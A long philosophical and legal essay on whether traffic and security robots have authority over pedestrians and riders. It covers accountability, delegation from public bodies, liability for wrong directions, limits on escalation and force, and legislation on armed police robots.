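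Darwall calls the reason created by a valid demand a second-personal reason, because it depends on one person's standing to address another. *The Second-Person Standpoint*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, a private who ignores it makes a mistake and also wrongs the sergeant, to whom he is accountable for obeying.

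An argument against robot authority can build on this account:

1. Someone has practical authority over you only if you are accountable to them for complying with their demands.
2. You can be accountable only to someone who can take part in relationships of accountability, which includes considering your excuse and answering for the demand.
3. A robot can't do this.
4. A robot therefore has no practical authority of its own, however accurate it is.

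The first premise follows from Darwall's definition of practical authority. The second goes further, because the definition makes the person who receives a demand accountable but doesn't say that whoever makes it must be accountable too. Darwall's account of what a wronged person can do, such as demand compensation, waive it or forgive, gives the second premise some support. If a rider blocks a robot's path and then apologises, the robot can play a recording that accepts the apology, but it isn't clear that anyone has forgiven him.

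Some philosophers may reject the third premise. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) treats it as an open philosophical and technical question whether an AI system could have authority over a person. It notes that if authority requires moral responsibility, AI systems arguably lack what they need to have it. They can produce sentences that look like moral judgements and reasons, but sceptics say the systems don't understand or endorse them. By that standard, the robot in Wuhu that asked a cyclist to move "for your safety" gave him a reason it could not take responsibility for.

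#### A duty owed to someone else

Raz raises the best objection. He denies that every duty gives someone else a right. To him, a duty is a reason that applies whatever you want and that excludes competing reasons. You could therefore have a duty to follow a robot's directions without owing the robot anything.

Darwall would reply that a moral duty must be owed to someone. He imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on people's feet but denies that anyone may demand it of him. This man follows a norm, but he can't consistently believe that others have a right to his care. But Darwall agrees with Raz that an authority's directives replace other reasons. *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* summarises his explanation, which is that real authority brings accountability with it.

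The two views can be partly reconciled for a traffic robot. A rider who ignores a correct direction may owe an explanation to the people he endangers, or to the police, but not to the robot. Darwall's argument therefore counts against the robot having authority in its own right, but it doesn't rule out riders having a duty to someone else to follow the robot's directions.

#### Whether authority needs intention

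Another argument against machine authority is that giving an order requires an intention. David Enoch holds that an authority must intend to give someone a reason to act and intend the person to recognise that intention. A robot that plays a recorded phrase when its camera detects a wheel over the line probably has no such intentions, although the officials who chose the phrase did.

Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, defend the opposite view about law. They argue that chatbots generate legal text without intending anything, and that this supports the thesis that law can exist without an intention behind it. In one of their examples, a councilman in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used a 49-word prompt to get a full draft law from ChatGPT in 2023. The 35-member city council adopted it without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The councilman said the others would never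 have voted on it if he had told them.

The case shows that a machine can write the text of a binding rule, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine can make a rule binding, because the draft became law only when the council adopted it. A robot's words could likewise bind riders if a public body with authority over the road had adopted them in advance.

### The argument from delegation

Nobody thinks that a traffic light has a right to be obeyed, but drivers still have a duty to stop at red. A city could say the same of its robots:

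1. A public body has legitimate authority to direct traffic.
2. It can exercise this authority through equipment that has none of its own.
3. A robot posted by that body gives only directions that the body has authorised.
4. People therefore have a duty to follow the robot's directions, which they owe to the public body or to the people it serves.

This argument is more promising than the other two for a traffic robot, because it doesn't require the robot to be wise or accountable.

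#### Where the authority comes from

The first premise is easier to defend for traffic than for most kinds of government. Functionalist theories hold that a state has authority when its rule is necessary for certain urgent moral ends, whether or not its subjects consent. Safe roads depend on coordination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that even the Nazi state may have had authority in some areas, such as traffic regulation.

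A rider may object that one wheel over the line makes no difference. Some functionalists answer with a principle of fairness, under which people who benefit from a just cooperative scheme should do their share. The rider gets home safely because others stop at red, so he should stop too. Robert Nozick's counterexample is a neighbourhood whose residents take turns entertaining everyone over a loudspeaker. Someone who merely hears the broadcasts does not seem to owe the others a day of work. Functionalists reply that the principle covers only benefits indispensable to a satisfactory life, which broadcasts are not.

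Road safety is much more likely to count as an indispensable benefit than a tidy queue for a train ride. A robot that manages a queue may therefore need to get its authority from the organiser or the owner of the premises. One of Owens's examples in *What Is the Problem with Authority* is a householder who orders a guest not to enter a room. He also doubts that an authority's greater wisdom fully removes the offence of being commanded. A shopping mall may have the right to tell visitors where to queue, but the visitors may still resent being told by a machine.

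Consent is another possible source of authority. A. John Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, people know how and when to consent, and refusing is neither difficult nor very harmful to them. A visitor who joins a queue with clearly posted rules might meet these conditions, but a pedestrian who walks past a robot on the pavement doesn't. In an example by Lea Brilmayer, a window washer swings into a boardroom and proposes a meeting. The board's silence doesn't bind it, because the window washer had no standing to propose one. Similarly, a company can't gain authority over a public pavement by sending a robot there and waiting for objections.

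One person's consent also can't bind other people. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) makes this point about digital platforms, where the data users share allows inferences about people who never agreed to the terms. Similarly, if a mall's robot tells a passer-by outside to step aside, the shoppers' acceptance of the mall's rules doesn't count as the passer-by's consent.

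#### How a robot differs from a traffic light

The strongest objection is to the third premise. A traffic light shows everyone in the lane a few signals whose meanings the law fixed in advance. A robot picks out one person, judges that he is breaking a rule and tells him what to do. If the judgement is wrong, the robot directs someone the public body never meant to direct.

Cities can reply that human officers make such mistakes too. An officer who misjudges a rider may still be entitled to direct him, because authorities routinely let officers use their own judgement. But an officer can listen to the rider, change the order and answer for it later. A robot that makes the same judgements needs people who can do these things for it quickly enough to help the rider.

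A software fault can also affect every robot that runs the same program, whereas an officer who misreads a junction misdirects people only at that junction. The Next Web notes that more than 100 Baidu robotaxis once froze in the middle of traffic in Wuhan. A faulty update could make a city's robots give a wrong direction at dozens of crossings before anyone noticed.

The delegation argument therefore works best when the public body tightly controls what the robot can tell people to do. A fixed set of gestures tied to the signal cycle is much like a traffic light. A spoken reminder is less like one, but a human check like the one in the Kyoto queue trial would narrow the difference, since a person would have approved the direction. If a robot composes its own orders with a language model, the city can hardly claim to have authorised each one. Such a robot could still give tourists useful advice,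 which doesn't require authority.

### Officers and devices in traffic law

A legislature can require people to obey equipment without giving the equipment authority of its own, as traffic codes in the United States do. Under the City of Portland's *16.10.050 Compliance Required*, pedestrians and drivers must obey a traffic control device placed in accordance with the city's traffic rules, unless an authorised officer directs otherwise. A separate duty requires people to comply with the lawful directions of an officer who displays a badge and has legal authority to direct traffic.

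The Louisiana Legislature's *Obedience to police officers, weights and standards police officers, and traffic signs* (1962) makes a similar division. One paragraph covers the lawful orders of police officers "invested by law with authority" over traffic, and the other covers devices "erected under authority" of state law, but neither mentions robots.

A robot would have difficulty qualifying as an officer under either text. Portland requires both a badge and legal authority, and putting a badge on a robot would meet at most one of these requirements. Louisiana's wording refers to police officers, and a machine doesn't become one by doing part of an officer's job. A legislature could change this, but a police department couldn't do so just by calling its robot an officer.

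A robot fits the category of a device more easily. If a city installed one at a junction under its traffic rules and programmed it to repeat the signals, a court might well treat it as an unusual kind of sign. The case would be weaker for a robot that patrolled on wheels, because it is less clear that anyone has "placed" or "erected" it. The wording of the instruction also matters, since "Stop here on red" could appear on a sign, while "the man in grey, move back" depends on the robot's judgement about a particular person.

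If a robot is neither an officer nor a device, its directions add no legal duty under these provisions. A rider who ignores a robot and rides through a red light breaks the law by running the light, not by ignoring the robot. Someone who refuses a robot's order to take a different pavement may have broken no law.

The Next Web reports that under Chinese law coercive powers belong to officers, not equipment, though it cites no statute. That would explain why Hangzhou's robots can't stop or penalise anyone. Riders may still have a legal duty to follow the robots' gestures, since drivers must obey traffic lights, which have no coercive powers either. The district government calls the robots near Shanghai's Expo centre auxiliary police, but that name alone can't give them an auxiliary officer's legal position.

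### When a gesture contradicts the light

Suppose a driver is waiting at a red light when a robot waves her forward because a fault has put it one phase ahead of the signals. Cyclists on the other road still have a green light. The Hangzhou robots are synchronised with the signals, which should prevent this, but equipment can fail.

Under the Portland code, the driver should stay where she is. Only an authorised officer can override a traffic control device, so a human officer with that authority could have waved her through, but a robot that isn't an officer can't release her from the duty to stop. If the robot counts as a device, two devices are giving her conflicting instructions, and the provision doesn't say which one prevails. Louisiana's provision doesn't say whether officers or devices take priority.

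The philosophical arguments also support following the light when the robot contradicts it. On Raz's view, a pedestrian has no good reason to think that the robot's directions are more reliable than the light. On the delegation view, the city has authorised the robot to repeat the signals, so it has no authority to contradict them. Looking more like an officer than the light does gives the robot no extra authority.

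A robot can deserve attention as an expert even where it has no authority. If the light is green but the robot signals a driver to stop, it may have detected an ambulance or a child in the road. Its signal may not oblige her to stop, but it is still evidence of danger. A green light normally permits her to go without ordering her to, and waiting a few seconds usually does little harm, so she should slow down and look, for the same reason she would if a passer-by shouted a warning.

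Designers can use this difference. A robot that detects a conflict should never wave anyone through a red light, and it should lower its arms if it loses contact with the signal controller. Designers could still let it signal "stop" on green when it detects a hazard, as long as drivers behind can see what is happening. If the signals fail completely, a robot could help coordinate traffic, but the city would need to decide in advance whether the robot's gestures have legal force and tell drivers.

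### Who answers for a wrong direction

A rider may be hurt because he obeyed a robot. Suppose a robot tells the rider to reverse behind the stop line, and he backs into a scooter that the robot's cameras missed. He can't hold the robot responsible in any useful sense, since it has no money to compensate him and can't explain itself to a court.

The law of agency, which governs when one person can act for another, offers a partial analogy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that an agent can bind a principal, the person the agent acts for, through actual or ostensible authority. Actual authority comes from what the principal has told the agent to do or what the circumstances imply. Ostensible authority arises when the principal's words or conduct lead someone else to believe that the agent has authority, and that person reasonably relies on that belief.

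A city that puts a police cap and vest on a robot and posts it at a junction gives the public the impression that the robot acts for the police. If a rider reasonably relies on that impression, the city shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by saying it never authorised the direction. The analogy with agency law has limits, because the robot isn't a legal person and agency law deals mainly with how an agent can bind a principal, not with compensation for injuries. An injured rider would normally have to rely on other law, such as the law on negligence or defective products.

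Another rule of agency law works badly for robots. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent who exceeds their authority is liable for the excess. For example, an agent who overspends on an overnight delivery might have to pay the $50 difference. If a city applied this rule to a robot, it could argue that every dangerous direction was unauthorised, and the injured person would have to seek compensation from a machine.

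It is fairer to hold responsible whoever controlled the part that failed. The police choose where to post the robot and which directions it may give, so they should answer for a plan that sends riders backwards into moving traffic. The manufacturer should answer if the software missed an obvious scooter or the robot lost synchronisation without shutting down. If a remote operator carelessly approved the direction, their employer should answer for it, especially if the employer gave the operator only seconds to decide. These are moral judgements, and how closely the law matches them will vary from place to place.

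A person who obeyed a robot may share the blame if the robot's mistake was obvious. The driver who followed the robot's directions through a red light ignored a clear instruction to stop, and she could probably have seen the cyclists. The man who reversed had less warning, and the robot's instruction seemed safe. Neither should take all the blame, because the city had encouraged people to trust its robots.

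A city that wants people to obey its robots can't consistently disown the robots' mistakes. Under the delegation argument, people have a duty to follow a robot's direction because the direction is really the city's. If the city says after an accident that the direction was only the machine's, it undermines the basis for that duty. Adams's requirement that an authority accept responsibility for its directives supports the same conclusion. According to Rabanos and Spaić, a 2023 Massachusetts bill drafted with ChatGPT took this approach to its own text, stating that any errors should be attributed to its human authors and not to the language model.

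The public also needs to know whom to hold responsible. In Huntington Park, no sign told visitors that the police robot's alert button didn't reach the police. A traffic robot should display the name of the public body responsible for it and a way to reach a person there. Its operators should keep a record of each direction, the state of the signals and any human approval, so that anyone who is hurt doesn't have to rely on memory to prove what the robot told them to do.

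## How far a robot may escalate

Even where people have a duty to follow a robot's directions, the robot isn't entitled to use every available means to make them comply. Escalation harms the person, whether through a moment's embarrassment, a police record or a broken wrist. If the robot turns out to have been wrong, it can't undo an injury the way it could withdraw a request.

### Ten steps

The table lists ten things a robot could do after a refusal, roughly from the mildest to the harshest.

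| Step | What it does to the person | Can the robot undo it? | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the direction | Takes a few seconds of attention and may irritate | Yes | The person may have missed it |
| Explain it | Gives the person a reason to weigh | Yes, if the reason was true | Any refusal, if there is time |
| Speak louder | Startles people and attracts onlookers | Mostly | Noise or distance, but not disagreement |
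| Move closer | Takes up the person's space and may frighten them | Yes, by backing away | The person can't see or hear the robot from further off |
| Name or shame | Exposes the person to onlookers | No | Almost nothing, beyond making clear whom the robot means |
| Record | Creates evidence that others can use later | Only by deleting every copy | A serious offence or danger |
| Report | Brings in someone who may help or punish | Partly, by correcting the record | A problem that needs a human decision |
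| Block the way | Removes a choice and may cause a fall or crash | Yes, unless someone gets hurt | Serious danger just ahead |
| Touch or push | Frightens and may injure | Not if it injures | Serious, immediate danger that blocking can't prevent |
| Use a restraint or weapon | Causes pain, injury or loss of liberty | Often not | An attack on another person, if anything |

The harsher steps need a stronger justification because the robot may be wrong. Suppose p is the probability that a refused direction was wrong, b is the benefit of a step if the direction was right, and h is its harm if the direction was wrong. The step does more good than harm on average only if

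(1 − p) × b > p × h

In the made-up example where people refuse 75% of wrong directions and 5% of correct ones, p is about 63%, so the benefit must exceed 1.7 times the harm. If they instead refuse half of the correct directions, p falls to 14%, and the benefit must exceed only about a sixth of the harm. Repeating a direction will usually pass this test in both cases because it does so little harm. Pushing a rider back behind a stop line would probably fail in both, since a fall beside moving traffic is far worse than a wheel over the line. A step that passes the test can still be unfair to the person it hurts.

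The order in the table is only rough. A robot can explain a direction when it first gives it. Recording may also start early, because a robot needs its cameras to detect a violation, but the system keeps the footage and links it to a person only after a refusal. Blocking someone's way is easier to undo than a police record, but more dangerous while it lasts.

Some robots combine several steps. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) describes a patrol robot at a Chinese train station that can reportedly detect wanted criminals, alert the police and follow the suspect until officers arrive. If the robot identified the wrong person, it would follow them through the station, and other travellers might take them for a criminal.

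Moving closer can also lead to a harsher step. If a heavy robot rolls towards a frightened pedestrian, the pedestrian may push it away. If the robot's software counted the push as an attack, the robot would then escalate further in response to a reaction it had provoked.

A robot sometimes has to name a rider so that he knows the message is for him. The Hangzhou robot's directional speaker at least limits who else hears it. Showing the rider's face on a screen would punish him by exposing him to onlookers, and the robot couldn't undo that exposure if it had identified the wrong man.

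The use of force starts lower in the table than one might expect. Welinder, writing about police robots, cites the International Association of Chiefs of Police, which counts as force whatever effort officers need to make an unwilling person comply. By that definition, a police robot that nudges a refusing pedestrian off the road is using force, even if it is unarmed. Blocking someone's only way out arguably counts too.

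### Two rules for stopping

The Kyoto researchers' queue robot stopped speaking after three failed attempts and left the matter to event staff. The Hangzhou robots instead send a record to the police.

Neither rule depends on why the person stayed put. If people listening to music missed each reminder as often as those in Taipei missed the anthem, 28% would miss all three, assuming each reminder gave them a new chance to notice. If their headphones made the same people miss every reminder, the figure would be about 66%. The queue robot's rule would let these people carry on, but in Hangzhou they could be recorded as ignoring warnings they never heard.

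A deaf pedestrian would not hear a robot's spoken reminders, however often it repeated them. In *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, Peter Asaro considers how hard it is to recognise people who need special consideration from police, including children, people with mental illness or a medical emergency, and people who are deaf or blind. Any rule that has the robot escalate after a fixed number of attempts will affect these people more than others unless the robot can recognise them or a human checks before it escalates.

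It made sense for the robot to go silent in the queue because little was at stake and staff stood a few metres away. If a robot did the same at a junction without an officer, a lane could stay blocked, and commuters might soon learn that nothing happens after the third reminder.

The prospect of a police file gives riders a reason to comply only if they know about it. It is unclear from published descriptions of the Hangzhou rule whether the third reminder warns that a report comes next. A warning would give the rider a last chance to move or explain, but it would also turn the reminder into a threat, which may provoke reactance.

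The two systems also involve a human at different stages. In the queue, an operator confirmed each case before the robot admonished anyone, which protected innocent people from both the reprimand and anything that followed. In Hangzhou, a human looks at the case after the third reminder, so the check can at best protect innocent people from a penalty.

Checking every warning first would have taken roughly one person's shift each day for the whole Hangzhou squad. The queue operator needed about 18 seconds per case. At that pace, checking all 230,000 warnings the squad had issued by mid-September would have taken about 1,150 hours, or just over eight hours a day since the robots were deployed on 1 May. But warnings probably bunch up in the rush hour, and a rider may be gone before the operator reaches his case.

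### Whether reporting is milder than insisting

Reporting the rider to a human can seem gentler than reminding him a fourth time. The robot stops talking, the crowd loses interest and the rider can leave. The robot doesn't startle him beside moving traffic or block his path with its 98-kilogram body. A human then decides what to do, and can close the case if the violation was trivial. If the robot kept insisting, the rider would be arguing with a machine that may not understand his answer.

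A report can have more serious consequences for a rider than another reminder. Even a fourth reminder only annoys him a little, and it ends when he moves off. A report may lead to a fine, and it stays in a system where other officials might find it later.

Reports triggered by refusal also tend to overrepresent the robot's mistakes, because people who have done nothing wrong are more likely to refuse. If 5% of warnings were mistaken and people refused all three reminders at the rates in the earlier example, about 44% of the reports would concern people who had broken no rule. Even if people refused half of the correct warnings, the share would be about 7%, still above 5%.

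Human review should remove some of these cases, but the reviewer mainly sees what the camera recorded. A picture of a wheel over the line won't show that the brakes had locked. The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, in *Policing Police Robots*, warns that requiring a human "in the loop" may mean little if that person can't tell how the robot produced its result. An officer with hundreds of files to clear may also find it easier to accept the robot's result than to question it.

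Penalties also risk punishing the wrong person. A robot can give a spoken reminder to "the gentleman in black" without knowing his name, and if the wrong man turns round, he can ignore it and ride on. A penalty has to go to a particular person, so the system must match the rider to a number plate, a face or some other record. If the match is wrong, the penalty may go to someone who was never at the junction and will find it hard to say what happened there.

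A person can contest a report only if they know it exists, can see the evidence and can put their case to someone who can cancel it. Press accounts of the Hangzhou squad don't describe how a rider could do any of this. Without such a process, a rider can do less about a report than about a reminder, which they can answer or ignore.

Filing a report takes a robot almost no effort, so it may file many of them. An annoying robot has to stay in one place to insist, but it could report every rider who passes. Human officers let many minor offences go, and Joh asks whether people would be better off if patrol robots enforced them much more often, especially in neighbourhoods that police already patrol heavily.

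Whether reporting someone is milder than continuing to admonish them depends on who receives the report and what it contains. A robot can ask a nearby attendant to check on someone who hasn't moved without naming the person, and this may bring help. It is milder than admonishing the person repeatedly in front of a crowd. Filing a report that identifies a rider and can lead to a penalty is harsher than giving another reminder, and the robot needs a stronger reason to do it than that the rider ignored three reminders.

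### What people expect of security robots

People already expect security robots to record and report them. Marcu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States in the summer and autumn of 2020 for *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (2023). They showed participants photographs of a K5, the model used in Huntington Park, edited into settings such as an airport, a playground and a residential street. None of the participants had knowingly met a security robot.

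Participants expected robots to have cameras, face recognition and a link to the police, and some imagined a Taser or a gun. One thought a robot might protect a car park by telling an intruder that it was taking his picture and reporting him. Another imagined bulletproof robots swarming round a school attacker and bringing him down. Some people may therefore obey an unarmed robot because they overestimate what it can do.

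Participants were willing to accept surveillance where the risk of crime was high, but worried that face recognition could identify people who had done nothing wrong. One participant saw the case for using face recognition to find a dangerous criminal, but thought speeding was probably not the best application. Stop-line violations are closer to speeding than to dangerous crime, so this participant would presumably object if a traffic robot used face recognition to add names to its files.

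Several women said they would feel safer with a robot than with a human guard. One would rather have a robot pat her down because it wouldn't grope her. This is a reason to let robots do some jobs that involve touch, provided the person accepts the search. A woman who had refused might feel very differently about a robot that searched her anyway.

Participants also worried about who controlled the robots and whether they would malfunction or discriminate. One participant could understand having a robot in a park to protect children, but feared that at night it would report homeless people sleeping there. The group disagreed about whether to trust police, city governments or companies with the robots. The sample was small and included no Black people and nobody over 64. Many participants were also thinking about that summer's protests against police violence.

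Marcu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Agrawal and Williams in which a security robot's perceived aggression had little effect on whether people followed its directions, but those who disobeyed felt less safe around it. If the same is true in public, a more threatening robot could frighten people who refuse without persuading them.

### Necessity and proportionality

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) set out how police should decide when force is acceptable. They apply to officials who exercise police powers, especially arrest and detention. A robot isn't an official, but an officer who sends one to deal with a refusal should still have to follow the principles. Robots may also need rules of their own. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) argues that robots equipped to use force will require "a systematic rethinking around use-of-force rules".

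Two of the principles apply directly to escalation. The necessity principle requires officials to try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and allows force only if other means remain ineffective or have no promise of working. The proportionality principle requires officials, when force is unavoidable, to act in proportion to the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate objective. Both principles concern force, but the same tests make sense for milder steps such as reporting.

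Force would be unnecessary against the rider with a wheel over the stop line, because the light will change within a minute or two and an officer could speak to him in the meantime. It would also be disproportionate to the aim of moving a bicycle back half a metre, so the robot would have to leave him there even if nothing short of force would move him.

A robot can sometimes go further when the danger is greater. If a child runs towards a bus and there is no time to call out, a robot could roll into the child's path, provided it was unlikely to knock the child over. It wouldn't have to give three reminders first, because the necessity principle doesn't require steps that have no prospect of working. Whether the child has refused a direction doesn't matter here, because the danger is what justifies the robot's action.

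This is why a robot shouldn't move up one of the ten steps each time someone refuses. Three ignored reminders show at most that reminders don't work on this person. They can help to satisfy the necessity test but not the proportionality test, because they don't show how much is at stake. A Hangzhou file on a rider who blocks an ambulance could pass both tests. A file on someone whose front wheel touches the line would be hard to defend as proportionate if it led to more than a warning.

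Deterring onlookers is a weak reason for a robot to hurt someone whose own conduct endangers nobody. Defiance may encourage others to ignore the robot, and a junction where nobody follows directions is dangerous. But the same harm would follow if the robot's directions were often wrong, and punishing refusal would then hide the errors.

Under the UN principles, officials dispersing an unlawful but non-violent assembly must avoid force or, if that isn't practicable, keep it to the minimum necessary. It would be odd to allow a robot to use more force than that against one peaceful person who won't change queues.

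The principles also require officials to give a clear warning before using firearms, unless this would be dangerous or pointless, and to get medical help to anyone injured as soon as possible. People affected by force must have access to an independent process, including a judicial one. By analogy, a robot should warn a person before reporting them, and the person should be able to challenge the report with someone other than the officers who deployed the robot.

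Another safeguard is harder to apply to robots. The principles protect officials who refuse unlawful orders to use force. Officials also cannot use obedience as a defence if they knew that an order leading to death or serious injury was manifestly unlawful and they could have refused it. An officer can refuse an order to shove a pedestrian, but a robot will normally carry it out unless its designers have made it incapable of doing so. The safeguard therefore has to come from the design or from the person at the controls.

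### A machine with no life to defend

Police usually have a further reason for using serious force, which is that someone is threatening their lives. Asaro argues that a robot can't have this reason. In Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, he points out that officers who use lethal force almost always say they were defending themselves, but "a robot has no right to self-defense". The argument has three steps:

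1. Officers usually justify lethal force by the danger to their own lives.
2. A robot has no life to lose.
3. A robot therefore can't justify lethal force in this way, whatever people do to it.

Joh explains that American courts judge an officer's force by whether it was objectively reasonable from the point of view of an officer on the scene. They make allowances for split-second decisions under stress, and in practice defer heavily to officers who say they feared for their lives, even if the fear was mistaken. A robot feels no fear, so the main reason for this leniency does not apply. Joh asks whether a robot's use of force should therefore count as reasonable in fewer circumstances.

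Joh concludes that if the law treats robots merely as property, police robots should not be permitted to defend themselves against human attack. She doesn't think robots are obviously just property, since some people already want to punish cruelty to robots as the law punishes cruelty to animals. She raises the possibility that a robot could use proportional, non-lethal force to avoid destruction, with a human authorising it. But a robot under attack can also lock its wheels, sound an alarm or drive away, and its owner can seek the repair costs later, so it is hard to justify giving someone an electric shock to prevent minor damage.

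#### Defending other people

The argument doesn't rule out force to protect someone else, because that justification doesn't require the robot to have a life of its own. Under the American standard that Joh quotes, police may use deadly force against a suspect who "poses a threat of serious physical harm, either to the officer or to others". The UN principles also allow firearms in defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, if less extreme means are insufficient.

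Cooney and colleagues base their case for robot force on this point. They define robot self-defence as a robot's use of force to protect a person in its care from an immediate physical threat when safe retreat isn't possible. Despite the name, the definition excludes robots that defend only themselves, because people can repair or replace them. In their online survey, participants in Japan and the United States accepted the idea, with some cultural differences. It is easier to accept the idea in a survey than to accept a particular robot, which could mistake a bystander pulling an attacker away for the attacker.

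Police in Dallas had already used a robot to kill in July 2016, when they detonated a pound of plastic explosive attached to a bomb-disposal robot near Micah Johnson, who had shot dead five officers. Joh describes this as the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. A person controlled the robot remotely. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, says it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer kills with a remote-controlled robot or a gun. One commentator for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from technology, compared the command to detonate the bomb with a sniper pulling the trigger.

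If a human makes the decision, the fact that a robot has no life of its own to protect does not rule out using it to defend others. But the operator's distance from the danger makes it harder to justify force as necessary. A post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva argues that an operator who is away from the scene is not under pressure to shoot first, and that a robot able to deliver a lethal attack can usually deliver a non-lethal one, such as tear gas. Welinder suggests that robots could make some threats less immediate and so reduce the need for deadly force.

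The same distance could lead police to use force more often by making force easier to use. Asaro compares armed robots with SWAT teams, the heavily armed units that American police created for bank robberies and armed riots. Police now overwhelmingly use these teams to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. He worries that a rare hostage rescue by a robot could justify a similar expansion.

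Asaro disagrees with Cooney and colleagues most about whether to build such machines at all. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) grants that a system might learn to recognise a gesture such as raised hands, but argues that the legal guidelines for police force involve subtler judgements. He calls on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent force against people. Cooney and colleagues think a robot need not be ethically infallible if it prevents some harm that would otherwise occur. The evidence so far supports Asaro's caution in public places, because the queue robot wrongly detected misconduct in 39 of 101 cases, in a setting far simpler than a fight.

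The dispute hardly matters for ordinary refusals. A rider who stays over the line isn't attacking anyone, so neither self-defence nor the defence of others gives a robot a reason to use force against him. If his position puts other people in danger, the robot can usually protect them by warning them or holding them back.

### Limits on force, and products that test them

Several robots on the market or in trials can do more than talk. Joh reports that AnBot, the Shenzhen airport patrol robot, can grab people with a mechanical arm and use an "electrically charged riot control tool" when a remote operator commands it. Cooney and colleagues describe guard robots made by the Japanese company Secom that can emit smoke. They also mention an American inventor's robot for traffic stops, which reaches from a police car to the car in front, issues tickets and carries a spike strip in case the driver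 tries to leave.

Cooney and colleagues cite a report that, in 2008, a security robot outside an American bar sprayed water at loiterers. Water is a mild weapon, but if the loiterers were only standing there, spraying them was an attempt to drive them away by force without any danger to justify it.

Newer robots may go further. According to the OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing*, Chinese firms presented humanoids for riot control and law enforcement at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing. The entry is an AI-generated summary that doesn't include makers or models, and part of it describes a different event, in which a store robot reacted aggressively to being pushed. It is weak evidence of what the riot-control robots can do, and it doesn't show that any police force has bought one.

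#### The makers' pledge and San Francisco's reversal

In 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised in an open letter that they would not weaponise their technologies, according to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mintz. The pledge binds only those who signed it, and makers may have little control over what buyers do. Cooney and colleagues note that in the same year the Russian military showed a robot dog, based on a Unitree model, with a grenade launcher on its back. The pledge covers only weapons, so a robot could block a doorway or hold someone by the arm without violating the pledge.

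At the end of November 2022, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted 8–3 for a draft policy that would have let police use robots with deadly force. FindLaw reports that the policy required the risk of death to the public or officers to be imminent and to outweigh "any other force options available". Before the end of the year, the supervisors voted unanimously for a temporary ban on lethal police robots instead, according to The Robot Report.

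#### The Massachusetts bills

The Massachusetts House of Representatives announced in *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026) that it had passed a robotics bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. The bill, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026), covers more than weapons. It would make it a crime to knowingly use a robot to threaten to commit a crime, to criminally harass someone, or to physically restrain someone or try to. A first offence could bring up to two and a half years in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Anyone harmed could also sue.

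The ban on restraint would apply "whether or not acting under color of law", so it would cover police as well as private companies. The bill's exceptions for police let them use robots with weapons or disrupters for purposes such as bomb disposal, or destroying property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. None of these exceptions clearly allows a robot to pin down a person who refuses to move. The bill doesn't define physical restraint, so a court might have to decide whether the term includes trapping someone in a corridor by blocking the way.

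Supporters had also filed a Senate companion bill, *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025). It was still before the budget committee at the end of June. The Senate instead added robotics provisions to a much larger package on 23 July. The Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026) summarises them as a ban on armed robots and on using robots to criminally harass or physically restrain people, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Senate then sent the package back to the House.

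The provisions don't appear to have become law. Legislators still have time, because new rules let them hold formal sessions after July on bills that have gone to committees of both chambers (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026). Neither chamber held a roll-call vote in the week of 23 November (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27*, 2026). In California, both chambers unanimously approved a bill on armed robots, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it would restrict useful police work.

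These measures mainly address the harshest steps a robot can take and leave most others to general law on privacy, policing and harassment. Under the Massachusetts House bill, a robot could threaten a rider with a fine, because imposing a lawful fine isn't a crime. It could also announce the rider's name to everyone at the junction and send his picture to the police, unless its conduct amounted to criminal harassment or broke another law.

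## Refusal by crowds and in emergencies

If 30 pedestrians walk past a robot that is signalling them to stop, each may have noticed that the road is clear, or one may have set off and the others followed. Their refusal is strong evidence that the robot made a mistake if they each decided separately, but it is little more evidence than one person's refusal if the rest were following. The robot also can't ask 30 people for their reasons, and in a packed street it may have no safe way to step aside.

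### Counting refusals

In the earlier made-up example, where people refuse 75% of wrong directions and 5% of correct ones, one refusal raises the probability that the direction was wrong from 10% to about 63%.

Suppose the robot gives the same direction to five people who can't see one another, and all five refuse. The odds of error start at 1 to 9, and each refusal multiplies them by 15, because people refuse wrong directions 15 times as often as correct ones:

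odds of error = 1/9 × 15⁵ ≈ 84,000 to 1

If four of the five copied the first, they would have refused whether the direction was right or wrong, so the probability of error stays at 63%.

Most groups fall somewhere in between. If each later person copies the first refuser with probability c and otherwise decides independently, each later refusal multiplies the odds by

(c + 0.75 × (1 − c)) ÷ (c + 0.05 × (1 − c))

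| Chance that each later person copies the first | Chance that the direction was wrong, after five refusals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.999% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 100% | 63% |

The robot should also count the people who comply. If it had addressed 20 people and only five had refused, the chance of error would be about 0.02%, assuming they decided independently, because about 15 of the 20 would be expected to refuse a wrong direction. With seven refusals the chance would be 36%, and with eight it would be 97%. A robot that counted only refusals would greatly overestimate its chance of error in a large crowd, where a few people will refuse almost anything. But people copy compliance as well as refusal, so a crowd that moved because the first person moved is weak evidence that the robot was right.

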